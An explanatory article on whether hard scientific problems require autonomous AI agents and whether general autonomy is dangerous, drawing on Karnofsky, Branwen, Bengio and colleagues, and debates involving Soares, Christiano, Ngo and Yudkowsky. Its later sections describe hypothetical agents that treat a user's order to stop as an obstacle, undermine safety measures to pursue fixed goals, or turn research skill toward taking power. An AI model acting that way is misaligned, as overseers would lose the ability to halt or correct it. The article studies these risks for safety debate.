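# Autonomous AI for hard problems: whether it is needed, and why general autonomy is a safety concern

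## What is meant by a tool, an agent and autonomy

Autonomy, in artificial intelligence (AI), is the degree to which a system chooses its own next steps without a person directing or approving each one. Researchers disagree about whether AI needs much of it to solve hard scientific problems, and about how dangerous it is. The argument is older than current AI, but it has become practical now that companies sell systems that browse the web, write and run programs, and work for long stretches after a single instruction. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly the result of writers using the words "tool", "agent" and "autonomous" to mean different things.

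Suppose a chemist wants a drug for a lung disease. She could use a narrow predictor, which is an AI built for a single kind of task. The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes one that developers train on a large set of chemical structures, each labeled by whether it turned out to be a useful drug. The predictor then sorts new structures into useful and useless. People do everything else, including choosing the disease and the structures to feed in. Doctors run the trials and decide whether patients get the drug.

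She could put her request to a question-answering model in ordinary words. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could reply with a list of proteins worth targeting, the reasons for and against each, some compounds, and an order in which to test them. It could also draft her funding application. After replying, it does nothing more until she asks another question, even if her test shows that the top compound kills the cells it was supposed to heal.

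An autonomous agent would get the same request and the tools to act on it, such as a search engine for papers, a computer to run programs and perhaps an account with a laboratory that does tests to order. It would search the literature, choose a protein, run the narrow predictor over a million compounds, send the best twenty for testing and read the results. If the top compound unexpectedly killed the cells, the agent would decide whether to drop the compound, treat the test as unreliable or give up on the protein, and then act on that decision. The agent need not be better at chemistry than the chatbot; it differs because it decides for itself what to do after an unexpected result.

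### Generality and autonomy are separate

The systems in the drug example differ in both generality and autonomy. The predictor is less general because it handles only one kind of task, while the language model and the agent can handle many, including tasks nobody built them for. The agent is more autonomous because only it chooses its own next steps. A system can have either property without the other. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, has neither, though it is important to biology.

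| | Little or no autonomy | Chooses its own next steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | AlphaFold: receives a protein's sequence, returns a predicted shape | A chess program: picks every move of a game and can do nothing else |
| **General-purpose** | A language model that only answers questions | A language model that acts in a loop, with search, code and other software at its disposal |

Autonomy and generality both come in degrees, so sorting systems into four boxes is a simplification. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades each property from 0 to 5. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, gets a 3 for autonomy and a 1 for generality. ChatGPT-3.5, an early chatbot, gets a 2 for autonomy and a 3 for generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later language model, gets a 3 for both when it has software tools to use. The most autonomous of the four examples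 is a Waymo self-driving car, which gets a 4 for autonomy but only a 2 for generality because it can only drive.

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet receive the same autonomy grade in those scores, although AlphaGo can only affect the stones on a board. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade "efficacy", a system's power to change its surroundings, separately, and there AlphaGo drops to 1 while Claude gets 3. So a high autonomy grade is not evidence of danger unless we also know what the system has autonomy over.

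Autonomy depends on more than an agent's skill. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and they treat it as a choice that developers make. Their scale has five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. As an operator, the chemist plans the project herself and asks the AI for specific help, such as a literature search or a summary. As a collaborator, she edits a plan the AI has drafted and keeps some of the tasks for herself. As a consultant, she comments on the plan and answers questions but can no longer take over the work directly. The same model could be used in all three cases. On this definition, a highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must ask before every action, while a program that can only use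 a calculator has high autonomy if it runs calculations in the background without supervision.

### What "thinking autonomously" can mean

The term "agent" has no settled definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace its looseness back to the 1970s and point out that leading AI companies still emphasize different properties. OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", emphasizes the user's absence. Anthropic's definition, which describes language models that "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage", emphasizes who steers the work. The term "autonomous thinking" is also used for at least three different abilities.

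A system may be able to *reason without step-by-step direction*. It divides a problem into parts, picks one, notices when an approach has failed and tries another. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes a related, older textbook definition by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, under which an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own percepts and learning. A system could be fully autonomous by this definition and still ask permission for everything it did.

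It may also be able to *act without approval*, which means placing the order, running the program or changing the file before anybody has confirmed that it should. People who catalogue commercial products tend to use "autonomy" in this sense. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 widely used agents and includes only systems that could reliably make at least three tool calls by themselves and had write access to a computer. (A "tool call" is a request to another piece of software, such as a search engine. This programmers' use of "tool" is unrelated to the idea of a whole AI system that serves as a tool.) The index uses "autonomy" to mean automation with no human in the loop, and expressly excludes independent volition. It uses words such as "choose" and "pursue" as shorthand for computational processes.

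Finally, a system might *choose its own goals*. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also grade systems on the complexity of their goals. The top grade is for a system that can generate its own goals without limit, and none of their four examples reaches it. In a weaker version, a system may take its task from a person but still adopt intermediate goals that nobody mentioned, or it may come out of training with a goal slightly different from the one its developers wanted.

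People who say that hard problems call for autonomy mostly mean autonomy in reasoning, along with as much unapproved action as the work requires. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* attributes the advantage of agents to their choosing which data to learn from, how long to compute, and which experiment to run next. An AI can make these choices in pursuit of a goal set by a chemist, without setting its own ultimate goals.

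People who see danger are thinking more of action and goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the range of actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). They claim that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would deal with most of the risk of losing control. On that account, a machine that reasoned brilliantly and unaided about lung disease, but had no preference about what happened next, would not pose these dangers. Bengio and colleagues also think such a machine could generate hypotheses and design good experiments, so they are among those who deny that science needs agents.

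If the three abilities can be separated, the two sides disagree less than it seems, because developers could allow the reasoning and withhold the rest. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book about the dangers of advanced AI, disputes that they can be. It argues that AIs "tend to get more driven" as developers train them to be more effective, and that longer tasks demand more initiative. Its evidence is a few episodes with particular models and the stated plans of the companies. Such episodes can show that skill and drive have sometimes arrived together, but not that every training method would produce both. Much of the real disagreement is about whether some method could keep them apart.

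### Karnofsky's distinction

The best-known attempt to distinguish tools from agents is in Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, from 2012. Karnofsky explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, would not recommend the institute, which was devoted to the risks of advanced AI. One of his objections was that the institute took for granted that a powerful AI would be an agent.

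Karnofsky defines a tool and an agent as programs that both calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The tool then displays the result in a form that a person can use: what A is, what it would probably lead to along the way, and which other actions also score well. The agent executes A. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by factors such as distance and traffic and shows the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect trickery from such a program, because it is not instructed to maximise anything through what it displays.

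A later post, *Tools versus agents*, illustrates the purpose of the display. Somebody asks an AI to prevent human suffering, and it finds two plans, one to kill all humans and the other to cure every disease and make everyone young and immortal. If the AI shows its plans before anything happens, a person can reject the plan to kill everyone.

Under this definition, a tool can be as intelligent and as general as an agent, because all the intelligence lies in the calculation that both perform. Karnofsky was arguing for a tool with general intelligence, which he thought could be extraordinarily useful and "far more safe" than an agent with the same intelligence. The same program can also be run as either a tool or an agent. Karnofsky counted the chess engine Rybka among the programs that people can easily run as tools, since it can show the move it rates highest and leave the player to make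 it. If Rybka makes the move itself, it belongs with the chess program in the right-hand column of the table.

This is harder to apply to the chemist because Karnofsky took the data set D as fixed, and most of the data that would identify the right drug do not exist until somebody runs the experiments. His reply was that a tool can recommend further data collection and explain why, and that people can then let it skip particular steps of human review once experience has shown those steps to work as intended. That seems reasonable, but it means that his tool gradually becomes more autonomous. The person's check can also weaken. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points out that the more users trust a tool, the less they examine its answers before carrying them out. A chemist who approves every suggestion without reading it is in effect using an agent.

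Another assumption is that calculating and executing are separate steps in the program, so a programmer can keep the calculation and leave out the execution. Karnofsky found this intuitive for intelligence in general, though he said he was not highly confident of it. The assumption fits route planners well but language models less neatly, because nobody writes a parameter P into a language model by hand.

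### How a language model becomes an agent

Developers first train a language model on huge amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. They then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model tries responses or actions and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. To make an agent, they add a scaffold, or harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act.

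*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the loop as a cycle of gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. In the chemist's case, the model might produce a line of text that requests a search for papers on a certain protein. The scaffold runs the search, adds the results to the model's input and calls the model again. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or the loop reaches a set limit.

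Reinforcement learning changes a model's dispositions, whereas a scaffold leaves the model unchanged and changes what its output can do. Bengio and colleagues hold that a model trained only to match human text has no goals, and that it typically gains them through further training to follow instructions and please human raters. They add that a scaffold can put even the untuned model to goal-directed use, by writing a goal into its input at every turn and letting it continue as a person with that goal would. The same model can therefore belong in either of the lower boxes of the table, and which one it is in affects how it can cause harm. A chatbot often does harm through a user who acts on its output, as Staufer and colleagues observe, while an agent can do harm directly, for instance by breaking into a website.

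### Three questions

Do hard scientific problems need autonomy, or would narrow tools and question-answering models be enough? Is general-purpose autonomy dangerous in itself? How far are today's tools from systems that direct their own work?

The writers above all consider agents dangerous but disagree about whether agents are needed, so answering one question does not settle the other. Karnofsky put the chance of a terrible outcome above 90% even for a vastly superhuman agent whose makers had done their best to give it benign goals. He thought that tools would be enough, as do Bengio and colleagues, whereas *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes agents as more intelligent and more profitable than tools.

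The other inferences are no more reliable. If only autonomous systems could find the chemist's drug, they would be just as dangerous, and we would give up more by avoiding them. If tools were sufficient, companies might build agents anyway, because customers prefer having a job done to being told how to do it. And turning a tool into an agent can be easy even when nobody has a good reason to do it. Bengio and colleagues accept that someone could turn even their own non-agentic design into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers. They see this as a reason to guard the system, but they still deny that science requires turning it into an agent.

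## The argument that hard problems need independent reasoning

People who think hard problems need autonomy argue mostly from theory. They say that an agent can do everything a tool can do and more, that choosing each observation based on the last one works better than following a fixed plan, and that nobody can write out a research project in advance. They also argue that people are slow, so a system that waits for their approval is slow too. These arguments do not all support the same kind of autonomy. Some show only that an AI has to keep reasoning as results come in, which a question-answering model can do if somebody keeps asking it questions.

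### An agent can always act as a tool

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen gives what he calls a trivial proof that an agent is never worse than a tool. An agent can behave exactly as a tool would by taking no action except communicating its answer, so the behaviors open to a tool are a subset of those open to an agent. The agent's best option is therefore at least as good as the tool's, and it is better when acting helps.

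This compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, whereas developers have to use whatever their training produces. Branwen himself says he is assuming that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and looks far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile. The comparison depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose that advice alone earns the chemist from the drug example 10 points on every project. An agent that also orders laboratory tests earns 12 points on projects where ordering tests helps, and 4 where it wastes her money. If the two kinds of project are equally common, an agent that can tell them apart averages 11 points, because it orders tests for one half and only gives advice on the other. An agent that always orders tests averages 8 and would do better as a tool. It would match the tool's average only if tests helped on three out of every four projects.

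Branwen also accepts that agents are harder to build, can need much more computation to train, and may need more data. He claims that they end up performing better, and that the gap probably grows as tasks become harder. This is a forecast about training that the proof does not establish.

He also uses the word "action" very broadly. Besides choices about data and computing time, he counts a neural network's choice of which parts of its input to concentrate on (a technique called attention) and even the choice of the network's design. These choices do make AI systems better, but none of them has to affect anything outside the computer, and ordinary tools already make some of them. AlphaFold2, the version of the protein program examined in Battleday and Gershman's *Artificial Intelligence for Science* (2024), uses attention to relate distant parts of a protein's sequence. If attention counts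 as agency, then AlphaFold2 is partly an agent, and we can no longer use the argument to decide whether a useful AI must be able to place an order with a laboratory.

Branwen's better evidence concerns learning by trial. AlphaGo's developers first trained it to predict the moves in a collection of human games. By his account, playing against itself then took it from professional to superhuman strength, partly because it could explore positions that never came up in those games. He also gives the example of a robot arm learning to pick things up. A recording of random arm movements would contain almost no successful grips for a program to learn from, but a program that tried its best guess and adjusted to the result would eventually succeed.

 

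AlphaGo could play millions of games because a program can simulate Go exactly. Nobody has such a program for lung disease, so the equivalent experience has to come from real experiments, whether a person or an AI orders them.

The proof also leaves out the person using the tool. A tool never orders a test, but the chemist who reads its advice can, so together they have the same actions available as the agent. The subset argument then no longer distinguishes the two arrangements. They still differ in speed, cost and the quality of the chemist's judgment. How much those differences matter depends on how much of research consists of choices that have to wait for earlier results.

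### Choosing the next test after seeing the last

Scientists often act only to learn something. *Decision Theory*, a set of lecture slides from the University of British Columbia, gives diagnostic tests and spying as examples of actions often taken only to inform later ones. Choosing such actions one at a time can have enormous benefits.

Suppose the chemist has 1,024 doses of a compound, ordered from weakest to strongest. The compound starts to work at one of them and works at every stronger dose, and she wants to find that threshold. She tests dose 512. If it works, the threshold is at 512 or below, and if it fails, the threshold is above 512. Either way, she has ruled out half of the doses. She then tests the middle of the remaining half, and so on. Halving 1,024 ten times leaves one dose, so ten tests are enough.

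Now suppose she has to choose all her tests before seeing any result. To tell whether the threshold is at dose 300 or dose 301, she must test dose 300. The same goes for every other pair of neighboring doses, and there are 1,023 pairs, so she needs 1,023 tests. With only ten tests, she could do no better than space them evenly and narrow the answer to a range of about 93 doses.

Branwen cites a general result of this kind from a 2010 work by Settles on active learning, in which a program chooses the examples it learns from. On a toy problem, active learning reduces the number of examples needed to reach an error rate of ε from an amount proportional to 1/ε to one proportional to log(1/ε). Dividing the permitted error by a thousand therefore takes a thousand times as many examples without active learning, but only a fixed number of extra examples with it.

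The chemist's rule, "test the middle of what is left", takes little intelligence, and a technician could follow it with pencil and paper. The saving comes entirely from choosing each test based on the result of the one before. The rule also doesn't require anyone to give up control, since a person could easily approve all ten tests.

She can get about 95% of the saving in tests that ten separate decisions would bring while pausing only once to look at the results. She could first test every thirty-second dose, which takes 31 tests and narrows the answer to a block of 32 doses, and then search that block with another 31 tests, for a total of 62. Fixed plans can also be faster. If a test takes a day and she has enough dishes, she can run all 1,023 at once and have her answer tomorrow, while the ten-test method takes ten days.

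The dose example is also unusually favorable to adaptive testing. In other experiments, such as those that divide patients among several treatments, Branwen estimates that adaptive testing could gain 50% or more over an even split, which is useful but far less than a hundredfold. He adds that a fixed design can be ideal when the experimenter cares equally about every treatment and their results are equally variable.

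Halving also depends on assumptions that somebody has to check. If each test has a 5% chance of giving the wrong answer, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60%, so the chemist should repeat some of them. Worse, the compound might work only between doses 300 and 400 because stronger doses poison the cells. The test at 512 would then fail, and she would follow the rule to higher doses and never test the range where the drug works. The rule is easy to follow, but she needs some understanding of drugs and cells to realize that it is the wrong one.

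### Research as a branching plan

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that real research is too unpredictable for a tool to print complete instructions on one page, as it could if research only involved halving a list of doses. He was responding to *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, an online dialogue about what would happen if somebody asked an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, for a plan to cure cancer.

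A plan made in advance has to cover every way the experiments might turn out. With 20 experiments in a row and 4 possible outcomes for each, there are 4^20 possible histories, or about 1.1 trillion. The plan would have to specify an experiment at about 367 billion separate points, although the researchers would reach only 20 of them. Soares adds that the right response to a surprising result is often to rethink the subject, and a complete plan would require that rethinking even for surprises that never happen. In his view, it makes far more sense to have a reasoner that thinks through the results that do occur. He describes reasoners as a way of compressing plans.

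dxu, in *dxu's shortform*, a collection of short forum posts, takes the point further. As the shortest route to a goal gets longer, the possible paths multiply until it is hard to say anything useful about them except where they should end up. A system that works from a short description of the destination can still choose among them, and dxu identifies this with goal-oriented reasoning.

A simple reply is to ask the tool again after each result. A commenter on the same dialogue suggested this for chess, where the AI would recommend an opening move and the player would then look at the board and ask for another plan. Other participants later raised the same objection directly against Soares's argument. For the 20 experiments, this means asking 20 questions. The tool never has to consider most of the trillion histories, because the earlier outcomes are already known when each question is asked.

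The reply succeeds against the claim that research requires an AI that acts without approval. Soares had already allowed that an oracle might request observations as they came in and then recommend one action at a time. He objected that such actions would be hard for a person to understand, so calling the system an oracle would give false comfort. That objection is about safety and does not show that the arrangement would fail to find a cure. He also said it was not obvious that curing cancer involves enough unpredictability for his argument to apply, since a vast amount of fast trial and error might find a cure.

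Even if the reply is right and a person carries out every experiment, the AI still needs autonomy in its reasoning. To answer the twelfth question well, it has to understand the first eleven results, notice if they undermine the approach, and propose a different one. So Soares's argument is good evidence against fixed plans but very little evidence against general-purpose tools that people consult repeatedly.

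Asking one question at a time can also produce bad advice if the tool considers only the next step. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* deals with programs that ask people questions to learn their preferences. (A POMDP is a mathematical model of sequential decisions made without seeing the whole situation.) The paper criticizes the rule "ask whatever is most informative now" for ignoring the value of later questions. In drug research, a day spent calibrating an instrument reveals nothing about the drug but may make the next ten experiments readable. A tool that scored each experiment only by its immediate information would never recommend calibration. The tool can plan several steps ahead and still recommend only one, so this is a reason for better planning, not for removing the person. Planning very far ahead is wasteful, though, because most of the results the tool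 imagines will never occur.

Problems vary a great deal in how much they depend on surprises from outside. One commenter on the dialogue asked why curing cancer should need an agent when winning at chess does not. The commenter argued that humans are poor at many kinds of abstract thinking, so a system much less agentic than a human might beat us at research, as such systems have at chess. Another replied that the answer depends on how difficult a task is and how entangled it is with the real world. The Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved conjecture about prime numbers, is very difficult but isolated, whereas starting a billion-dollar company is both difficult and entangled. On that view, a question-answering system should get furthest in mathematics. A failed line of proof is a surprise too, but the system can discover the failure and try another line while still working on its answer.

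The reply that people can approve each step gets weaker as the number of steps grows. A million approvals at one minute each take about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of one person's full-time work. Hiring more people helps if the steps are independent, but if each step depends on the last, the approvals have to happen in order, and even people working in shifts around the clock would need almost two years.

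But few projects need a million approvals, because most steps in a long computation have no effect outside it. If only one step in ten thousand spends money or touches a living cell, a person can make the hundred decisions in less than two hours at the same rate. However, the person no longer sees how the system got there. A hundred recommendations may rest on 999,900 steps that nobody read, and an early mistake could affect all of them. A reviewer could instead inspect the work every hour, which comes to about 1,040 reviews over six months of 40-hour weeks. That would catch more mistakes, but it might also discourage good work whose value doesn't show within the hour.

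### The cost of waiting for people

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, quantifies how much human approval limits the speedup from faster machines. If people account for a share h of the time a project takes, and everything else becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s) times faster. If people take half the time, making the machines ten times faster speeds up the project by a factor of 1.8, and making them a hundred times faster speeds it up by a factor of 1.98. The factor cannot exceed 2, however fast the machines become.

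Branwen applies this to high-frequency trading. If a human overseer causes half of the delay in a trading program's decisions, the program can never run more than twice as fast as it does now, which he considers a crippling disadvantage. It probably is, because a trader who arrives a moment late may get nothing. But delay doesn't make a drug impossible to discover. A drug found in two years instead of one still cures people, although some may die waiting for it and the company may lose its lead over a rival.

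How much time autonomy would save depends on what else the project is waiting for. Suppose a round of the chemist's work takes 16 days: 14 for the cells to grow, one for computation, and one for her to read the results and approve the next test. Removing her step saves one day and makes the work about 7% faster. Suppose a programmer uses an AI that takes 6 minutes to write and test some code, then waits 54 minutes for the programmer to look at it. Removing that wait makes the work ten times faster. So the pressure to remove people should be much greater in software and mathematics than in biology, at least until laboratories become faster.

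In some cases, human review is too slow to work at all. The hot gas in a fusion reactor can become unstable within thousandths of a second, so no person could approve each adjustment of the magnets. This is a good argument for autonomy but not for generality, since a controller that can only adjust magnets would be enough. A project may also need so many decisions, each depending on earlier ones, that people could not review them in a lifetime. It is hard to name a scientific problem that is certainly like this, because someone may find a way to group the decisions or move most of them into a simulation.

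People can also make the results worse. Branwen describes "advanced chess", in which a human and a chess program play as a team. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later the humans mainly picked among the program's suggestions. From around 2007, by his account, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. If the same happened in science, a chemist's veto would throw away good experiments, not just delay them. But chess players find out who was right at the end of every game, while a drug project may take years to show whether a veto was wise. Until then, nobody can be confident that the AI's judgment is better than the chemist's.

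### Finding the right problem

So far the chemist has known what she was looking for. Battleday and Gershman argue that this leaves out the most difficult part of science. Their "easy problem" is finding the best solution once somebody has specified the inputs, the outputs and a way of scoring the answer, which they admit can be extremely hard. Their "hard problem" is working out what to solve in the first place. They write that great scientists are usually "ordinary optimizers of extraordinary optimization problems".

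They divide the hard problem into deciding which phenomena a theory should explain and deciding how existing knowledge constrains the theory. Scientists rarely settle these for good. They try to solve a problem, find a contradiction or an unexpected result, and go back to change the problem. They think this happens in everyday science as well as in revolutions, for example when a new graduate student looks for a topic.

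Their first case is oxygen. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that metals released a substance called phlogiston when heated, which made it difficult to explain why heated lead got heavier. In the 1980s, Rose and Langley wrote a program, STAHLp, that seemed to rediscover the answer. They gave it two premises: that mercury consists of phlogiston and a powder called calx of mercury, and that the calx yields mercury and a colorless gas. The program derived a contradiction from these, worked backwards to find its source, and repaired it by adding oxygen to one of the premises.

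Battleday and Gershman object that the programmers had already done the difficult part by picking two statements from a mass of inconsistent observations and letting a gas count as an ingredient. In Antoine Lavoisier's time, most chemists in continental Europe did not think that air took part in chemical reactions, and they did not routinely measure it. There was no equation to balance until Lavoisier brought air into chemistry, measured it, and tracked the total weight before and after a reaction.

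They make a similar criticism of AI Feynman, a program that finds physical laws in tables of numbers. It recovers Newton's law of gravity when given the masses and positions of two objects, the gravitational constant and the resulting force, but Newton had to decide that those quantities mattered. Likewise, James Clerk Maxwell reached his theory of electromagnetism through a series of provisional mechanical models. He imagined the field as a medium full of spinning vortices, saw that neighboring vortices would rub against each other, and added small wheels between them, which gave him a way to represent electric current.

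AlphaFold2 is perhaps their most interesting case, because it solved a problem biologists badly wanted solved. It cut the average error in a predicted protein structure from 0.3 to 0.1 nanometers, which was accurate enough for biologists to use. Battleday and Gershman attribute much of that success to its designers, who set out to predict only the final shape of a chain of amino acids, whereas biologists had wanted to explain how it physically folds. Predicting only the shape let the designers use huge databases of related sequences, which contain little information about the folding process. The program still does not explain folding, and it is less reliable for proteins without well-studied relatives.

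These cases show that people found the problems for some famous programs. They are weaker evidence that an AI could not do so, since nobody had designed those programs to try. The authors call the AI Scientist, a 2024 system built on language models, arguably the first to address the hard problem. It proposes ideas for improving a small machine-learning program, checks online whether they are new, tests them and writes papers about them. Its ideas were mostly modest, such as splitting a variable in two or adding a component that had worked elsewhere. People had also given it the starting program and the measure to improve. The authors' statement that only humans can solve the hard problem describes the systems of 2024, and they left open whether the AI Scientist's successors would do better.

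It is also unclear whether finding problems requires autonomy. A person can choose the problem and use a tool to solve it, as AlphaFold2's designers did, or a general-purpose tool can suggest problems for a person to choose from. Battleday and Gershman think an artificial scientist would need tastes and preferences to determine which questions are worth asking. But preferences about questions are different from goals for how the world should turn out, and Battleday and Gershman expect the first such systems to resemble beginning graduate students who need expert guidance. Their argument supports generality more than autonomy, because a program that only predicts protein shapes has no way to assess whether something else would be more useful to predict.

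By 2026 chemists were also leaving some of the specification to AI. *Tool Use and "AI Scientists"* (2026), a post by a professional developer of chemistry simulations, describes what a language-model agent must decide to simulate a drug molecule attached to a protein. The agent has to repair gaps in the protein's structure, choose a model of the forces between atoms, and decide how long to run the simulation, which properties to analyze, and what insights to look for. The author reports that current models can often find good answers to all of these if they have time to experiment and correct themselves. Making these choices goes beyond optimizing a score someone else has defined, although the evidence is one practitioner's experience and not a controlled test.

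The post's example of a complete assignment is much closer to the easy problem. A person asks the agent to screen a given set of compounds, simulate the promising ones, score their interactions with the protein and propose 20 new compounds. The agent makes many choices, but the person has already decided what counts as a good compound.

The same post also argues against a more ambitious view, which its author says people usually imply rather than state, that AI will reason from first principles and make much of conventional theory and modeling obsolete. Such an AI would have solved the hard problem in Battleday and Gershman's sense, because it would be choosing its own concepts. The author, who admits to a bias, expects general agents to keep using specialized simulations indefinitely, because these take less compute to run and provide an outside check on the agent's reasoning. For example,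 if an agent is convinced that a molecule fits into a protein, a simulation can show that the molecule is too big. This kind of check can correct the agent's answer but can't reveal that the chemist chose the wrong protein.

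## The argument that general autonomy is dangerous in itself

A research project needs someone or something to keep working toward the result when experiments fail and money runs short. Nate Soares argued in 2023 that an AI able to do this would be dangerous for the same reason it would be useful. AI systems at the time were poor at long, unpredictable projects and showed little sign of wanting anything, and Soares claimed that these two facts were more or less the same.

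By "wanting" he means a pattern of behavior, regardless of what happens inside the system. A chess program wants checkmate in this sense, because it tends to reach checkmate however its opponent plays. We don't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to talk about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

The chemist's agent would have to find another compound when the first one kills the cells, and another laboratory when the usual one closes. An agent that changed its target after every setback would never find a drug. Soares therefore thinks an AI that succeeded at such projects without wanting anything would be close to a contradiction. The danger appears when the chemist tries to stop the project, because her decision is then another obstacle to finding the drug, and the agent is good at overcoming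 obstacles.

Soares adds that an AI need not end up wanting what its developers trained it to pursue, though he admits he gives even less argument for this. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people invented birth control. They wanted good meals, warm nights and the admiration of friends, which had usually led to children in the past. If something similar happened to the agent, it might work on the drug for years and turn out to want something else.

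### Wants that change with the prompt

Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the training of AI on human ratings, replied that language-model agents already want things in Soares's sense. If someone asks an agent how to achieve X, it suggests a plan, and if an obstacle appears, it suggests a way around it. But if the person then asks for Y, the agent works on Y, so people can control what it wants in this sense by changing the prompt.

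Christiano thinks the argument uses two meanings of "want". In the weak sense, a system that completes a long task wanted to complete it, almost by definition. In the strong sense, a system that wants something has a goal that its users cannot change or test for, and it will undermine their safety measures to achieve it. The chemist is an obstacle only to a system that wants something in the strong sense. If an agent takes its goal entirely from her latest instruction, and she tells it to stop and write up its results, it will want to write them up and have no reason to resist.

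So Soares's argument also needs the premise that some goal stays the same when the instructions change. A participant who mostly sided with Soares accepted that this was a separate step. He wanted to establish first that AIs that succeed at long tasks also want things, and to argue separately about whether people could see and control those wants.

Another participant described how an AI might work toward a long-term goal without having that goal itself. Suppose a project lasts six months and a person rates each hour of the AI's work by how much it seems to help. Training on those ratings, which turns the hourly review from the previous section into a training method, would teach the AI to do work that the reviewer rates highly each hour. The AI would resemble an employee who cares only about today's tasks and works for a manager who thinks further ahead. The participant accepted that this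 method might perform much worse than training on the final result, though he thought that was uncertain.

He found the language-model agents of 2023 reassuring because people had written the scaffold that kept them on target and could read their intermediate goals in the text they produced as they worked. He expected to find agents less reassuring if most of their ability came from reinforcement learning. A scaffold can also supply a goal that the model lacks. The more obstacles such a system meets, the more freedom its owners will be tempted to give it.

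Christiano expects more capable systems to be more likely to want things in a worrying way. He thinks a system that earns high reward in many different situations is particularly likely to want reward, or something that has reliably accompanied it. A new prompt would not remove that want. But he links it to general competence and the way developers train systems, and sees no compelling argument that long tasks in themselves cause it.

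The two sides found it hard to agree on a test. One participant gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI would write novels that win at least half of blind comparisons with randomly chosen bookstore novels. He was 85% confident that, if this happened, an AI about as tool-like as GPT-4, a 2023 language model, could do it. But he admitted that he did not know how to define "tool-like" in a way that Soares would accept. Without such a definition, either side could cite a successful novel as evidence for its view.

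### Red cars and blue cars

In September 2021 the AI researcher Richard Ngo had put a related question to Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Ngo thought developers might build AIs that understood the world much better than people do but were much less agentic. Such AIs could help with research, including on AI safety, before anyone built one capable of taking power.

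Yudkowsky compared this to building a system that can drive only red cars. Even if the developers trained it only on red cars and it never drove a blue one, it would still have nearly everything it needed to do so. They could also train it to refuse to drive blue cars, but that would not make it unable to. He believes that science and taking power also have a great deal in common, so training an AI to do science will tend to make it able to take power.

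On Yudkowsky's account, designing an experiment and taking control of a company both involve searching for actions that lead to particular results. A scientist forms hypotheses about the world, then looks for an experiment whose outcome would distinguish between them. Somebody who wants control of a company looks for actions that would give them control. He thought an AI that only interpreted data from other people's experiments would be safer than one that designed its own, because it would have less need to search for actions. That restriction is a problem for the chemist, who wanted the agent mainly to choose the next experiment.

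His best evidence is human history. Natural selection favored ancestors who chipped better handaxes and outwitted their neighbors. It never selected for the ability to build nuclear power plants, but the brains it produced eventually let people build them. So selection on a few tasks can create very general abilities.

A commenter on the dialogue pointed out that evolution did not select for proving theorems, so any species that proves them must be using abilities that evolved for other purposes. Humans show that one general mind can both prove theorems and serve those other purposes, but they are weak evidence that every mind good at mathematics must be general, since developers can train an AI directly on theorems.

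Ngo's own reply also relied on the difference between evolution and training. Our ancestors had to stay alive in dangerous surroundings and compete with each other, so human brains are well adapted to seeking power and poorly adapted to science. It should therefore be easier to build an AI that equals Einstein at physics than one that equals an exceptional politician at gaining power. Training an AI only to answer questions would do little to develop the traits it would need to pursue goals in the world.

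One such trait is staying on task for a long time. Ngo imagined an agent trained on experiments lasting hours or days that might interpret the data brilliantly but forget what it was doing after a week or a month. Yudkowsky answered that models can exceed such limits, citing Transformer-XL, a language model trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) that also worked on passages of about 4,000. Ngo said a tenfold extension did not surprise him. Even that would matter, because an agent trained on eight-hour tasks could then work for two 40-hour weeks.

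Ngo and Yudkowsky also drew different lessons from GPT-3, then the most prominent language model. Ngo noted that it could do some reasoning without being very agentic. Yudkowsky attributed its performance to a huge number of shallow, memorized patterns and suspected that enlarging such models would not be enough to produce general intelligence. Ngo added that he would have been much less optimistic if models had needed reinforcement learning in complex environments before they could reason. They did not need it, which supports his view. But Bengio and colleagues report that developers now typically train agentic systems to maximize reward, so GPT-3 is weaker evidence about current agents than it was about the models of 2021.

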